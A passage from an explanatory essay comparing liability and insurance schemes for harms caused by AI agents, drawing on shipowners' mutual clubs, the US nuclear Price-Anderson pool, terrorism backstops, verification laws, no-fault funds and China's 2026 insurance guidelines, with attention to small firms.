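Shipowners solved a similar problem by insuring each other through protection and indemnity clubs, which are non-profit insurers owned by the shipowners they cover. Twelve of these clubs insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to UK P&I Club's *Enclosed Space Entry*. The clubs compete for members but share their largest losses.

According to Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025), a club pays the first $10 million of a claim, and the clubs together share the next $90 million. Reinsurance covers most losses from $100 million to $2.35 billion, with another $1 billion layer above that. If a member's ship causes a $60 million oil spill, its club pays $10 million and the clubs together share the other $50 million.

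Small shipowners can join too. *The Shipowners' Club reports a 99.6% combined ratio*, a summary of the club's 2025 results, lists 8,296 members with 35,378 small and specialist vessels. The club's premiums after reinsurance were $270.8 million, or about $7,700 a vessel. Premiums exceeded claims by 41%, and nearly all of the difference went on running costs. Insuring many small customers is evidently expensive even without a profit, but a small owner gets access to the same shared layers of cover as the largest fleets.

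If 1,000 small AI vendors with five clinics each formed a club to share the cost of claims, and their own mistakes led to 50 claims a year of $100,000 each, each clinic's share would be $1,000 a year plus running costs. A year of high claims against one member would barely raise the others' shares.

A pool in which clinics insure one another would fail if a faulty update to a shared model injured one patient at every clinic, because every member would owe money at once. Shipowners' insurance clubs rarely face this problem because ships rarely sink at the same time. An AI club would need reinsurance for such losses, and it might charge less to members whose models differ from everyone else's.

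A club can also keep newcomers out. Existing members have a good reason to reject careless applicants, but they may also reject a competitor and call it careless. Shipping has twelve clubs, so an owner rejected by one can apply to another, but a new industry might start with only one club.

### Every reactor pays

The American nuclear industry has a compulsory pool. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of reactor operators to encourage private investment in nuclear power, and in return the operators must show that they can pay large claims. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the federal nuclear regulator, gives the current layers:

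| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Every reactor in the pool, in equal shares | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge | The same reactors, if a court finds that the first two layers may not be enough | Up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
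| Beyond that | Congress must decide whether to provide more relief | No fixed amount |

Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The insurer pays $500 million, and each of the 95 reactors owes about $47 million of the rest, wherever it is. The regulations cap payments for one accident at $24.7 million per reactor per calendar year, so the payments would take two years. Operators must prove each year that they could pay, for instance with a bond or a letter of credit, but nobody holds the $15 billion in advance. If an operator defaults, the regulator can pay its share and claim the operator's property.

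The largest test so far was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The private insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within their own layer of coverage. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses during the emergency. The industry pool has never had to pay for a disaster of the size Congress had in mind.

Because all operators pay for a bad accident, each has a reason to worry about the others. Trout describes a case in which the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, sent warnings that had been ignored to a utility's board and to the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer. Without such pressure, equal shares would make operators less careful, because an operator at fault pays the same as a careful one, only about 1% of what the pool owes in the $5 billion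 example.

The pool treats small operators reasonably well because each company owes one share per reactor. Only power reactors of at least 100 megawatts pay in, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). But a 100-megawatt reactor normally owes as much as one ten times its size, so the scheme is hard on the smallest plants that have to join.

Trout, who wants the most advanced developers to carry compulsory insurance, would also copy the nuclear liability rules. The developer alone would be liable for a defined catastrophe, regardless of fault and up to a cap, so small deployers would owe nothing. Victims or taxpayers would bear any damage above the cap. Trout replies that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap set well above those assets and backed by compulsory insurance would get victims more money than unlimited liability does.

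Price-Anderson fits AI badly for other reasons. CSIS notes that the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, and any accident would happen at one of them. AI runs inside millions of business processes, and a faulty model could harm people through thousands of firms that have no regulator in common. It would be hard to agree on when a catastrophe had happened or which firms should contribute.

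Equal shares would also be a poor way to fund an AI pool. CSIS describes a proposal by Trout and colleagues for about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. If five developers split a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe up to $4 billion, and few start-ups could afford to join them. If developers contributed in proportion to sales, a newcomer with 0.1% of the market would owe up to $20 million. That would still worry a start-up, but the company could probably insure against it.

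### A government behind the insurers

Governments have sometimes promised to pay the worst losses after insurers withdrew. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993 after IRA bombs in London, and the United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. CSIS recommends preparing an AI backstop in which developers and insurers pay first, an industry pool pays next and the federal government covers only what is left.

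A free backstop can subsidise large operators. Suppose the government pays for all harm above $100 million from a single operator's mistake. The company with 5,000 clinics has a 1% chance a year of causing $500 million of harm, so the promise is worth $4 million a year to it, or $800 per clinic. A vendor with five clinics can cause at most $500,000 of harm with a similar mistake, so it will never receive anything. The promise also weakens the large company's reason to release its updates in stages. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues similarly argue that the terrorism programme works as a subsidy and has encouraged carelessness.

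The government could avoid much of this by charging for the cover and limiting it to failures of a shared model, which hit small and large deployers alike. It would also have to define precisely what triggers a payout. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and settled only in January 2024.

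The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI is uninsurable. According to CSIS, they argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as one did for hacking. CSIS answers that a backstop would then cost nothing because it would never be used. It would make no payments, but the promise of a rescue can still encourage carelessness.

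### Approval that lowers liability

Some legislatures want licensed outside experts to check AI systems, with some protection in court for firms whose systems pass. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, paid for the CSIS report that recommends it. The experts would help insurers, who often can't see how a customer uses AI.

Connecticut has made the most legislative progress. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot with up to five verifiers, starting in July 2027. According to CSIS, participation is voluntary, and a court would give a verifier's approval of a system some weight as evidence. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August 2026, would give much stronger protection. It would presume that the owner of a verified system is not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier checked, unless the victim has clear and convincing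 evidence of intentional misconduct, lies to the verifier or hidden risks.

Under the Ohio bill, the father would probably lose if a verifier had approved the booking agent's medical safeguards. Proving that the clinic was careless would not be enough, so he would bear the $100,000 himself. He would have a much better chance under Connecticut's version.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the credit rating agencies that approved bad mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier that rejects too many developers would still lose business to one that rejects fewer.

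Verification is also a fixed cost, so a large vendor could get a legal shield that a small one couldn't afford, even if their agents were equally safe. A draft federal bill avoids part of this problem by requiring verification only from advanced-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

A better use of verifiers may be to have them publish what they find. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a developer has a reason to improve its system when customers can see how accurate it is. Publishing the findings would give developers that reason without making it harder for injured people to sue.

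### Paying victims without a lawsuit

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability, immunity in return for audits, and a fund that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. If injuries cost an average of 10 cents per conversation, as in the earlier example, a charge of that size would pay for all of them. A clinic whose agent has 40 conversations a day would pay about $1,460 a year, and a company with 5,000 such clinics would pay 5,000 times as much.

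A fund like this is easy on small firms and on the father, who wouldn't need a lawyer. But careful and careless firms pay the same 10 cents. Charging firms according to their claims would barely help, because a clinic has too few claims to show how careful it is. The fund would work best alongside fines for the worst conduct or a right to recover payouts from reckless firms.

### China's insurance guidelines

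China has tried to make insurance easier to get instead of changing who is liable. On 2 March 2026 four government bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insurance for new technology. According to CSIS, the guidelines make AI a priority and call for a national system of reserves to support specialised policies and for pilots in the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content has infringed someone's copyright, used their likeness or damaged their reputation.

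CSIS thinks this gives Chinese firms an advantage over American ones, whose insurers are withdrawing. Premiums for technology insurance in China reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole industry. But that growth came before the guidelines, and the figures include technologies other than AI and don't show how many small firms bought cover.

Cheap insurance would help small deployers, whose main problem in the United States may soon be finding any insurer. But a state insurer under orders to sell more policies may charge and inspect too little. Private cyber insurers did little to improve their customers' security even without such orders. PICC's policy, as CSIS describes it, also wouldn't pay for the father's bleeding stomach.

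### The designs compared

The table covers each design separately, but a legislature could combine several. Joint liability and a scaled insurance minimum work well together, for example, because the minimum gives a platform less reason to refuse small customers.

| Design | Does the party able to prevent harm pay? | Are victims paid? | Can small firms enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer liability | Yes, if it makes the deployer check the AI | Only if the deployer has money or insurance | Easily if they ignore the risk, less easily if they insure against it |
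| Developer liability | Yes, once the AI is too accurate to be worth checking | Usually, if the developer is large | Deployers can, but developers may struggle |
| Joint liability that contracts cannot shift | Yes, if courts divide the fault well | Yes, if either firm can pay | Yes, unless platforms refuse them |
| Insurance minimum scaled to activity | Yes, if insurers check their customers | Up to the minimum | Yes, if insurers will sell them cover |
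| Mutual pool | Partly, because members share the cost and watch each other | Yes, unless most members fail together | Yes, if the pool admits newcomers |
| Nuclear-style industry pool | Weakly, because the other firms pay most of it | Up to the cap | Yes, if contributions follow sales |
| Free government backstop | No, above the threshold | Yes | Yes, but large operators gain more |
| Verification that lowers liability | Only if the verifier is strict | Less often than under ordinary liability | Only if they can afford the verification |
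| No-fault fund | No, unless the charge reflects safety | Yes, and quickly | Yes |
| China's insurance guidelines | Only if insurers price and inspect carefully | Only for the harms that policies cover | Probably, but no figures show it yet |
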